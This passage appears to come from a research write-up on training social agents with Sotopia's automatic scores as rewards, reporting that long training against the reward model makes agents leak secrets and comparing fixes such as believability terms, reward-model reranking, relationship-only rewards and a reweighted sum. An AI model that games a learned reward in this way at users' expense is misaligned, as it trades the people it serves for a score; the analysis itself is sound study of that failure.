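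In 2023, Zhou and colleagues suggested using Sotopia's automatic scores as rewards, and most of the later training papers do so. They foresaw the danger of manipulation and released Sotopia under a licence meant to prevent its use for building manipulative agents. The licence can stop someone who intends to build such an agent, but training on the scores could still produce one by accident.

### What researchers have tried

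Adding believability to the reward brought the secret score back to −0.08, almost exactly the cloned model's level. It also reduced goal completion to 7.11, well below the cloned model's 7.80, and reduced relationship from 3.08 to 2.61. The agent kept its secrets but got worse at most of what it was supposed to learn, so this is more like a failure of training than a remedy.

Using the reward model only to choose among the cloned model's replies also avoided leaks. On the hard scenarios, this method with the three-score reward model had a secret score of −0.01, against −0.26 for the agent trained on the same reward. Goal completion barely improved. The result suggests that the cloned model rarely produces a leak among its candidate replies, or that the reward model doesn't pick the replies that leak. The leaks appear only after long training against the reward model.

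The best published compromise is an agent that Yu and colleagues trained for comparison but didn't recommend. It was rewarded for relationship alone and scored 8.33 on goal, −0.03 on secrets and −0.05 on social rules. Its goal score is 0.24 below the three-score agent's, though part of that difference may be noise. The relationship-only agent is probably the better choice for a designer who cares at all about secrets, at least when the partner is the cloned model.

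An obvious further step is to add the secret score itself, and the published averages give an idea of how much weight it would need. Suppose the reward were the plain sum of goal, relationship, knowledge and secret, without any rescaling:

three-score agent: 8.57 + 3.81 + 6.00 − 0.61 = 17.77

relationship agent: 8.33 + 3.95 + 5.54 − 0.03 = 17.79

At equal weight, the discreet agent and the one that leaks score the same, so the reward would not favour either in training. If secrecy counted double, the discreet agent would be ahead by 0.60. This assumes that the judge detects leaks as well during training as it did in the test. It also assumes that the agents don't change their behaviour in response to the new reward, although they would.

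Jiang and colleagues include all seven scores in their reward. Their chart shows the social rules score, and they report that their agent did better than both the untrained model and Sotopia-RL on every score shown. The improvement in social rules may come from rewarding that score, training on whole conversations, or filtering out bad lines, since they changed all three together. The chart leaves out the secrets score, so there is no published number for it.
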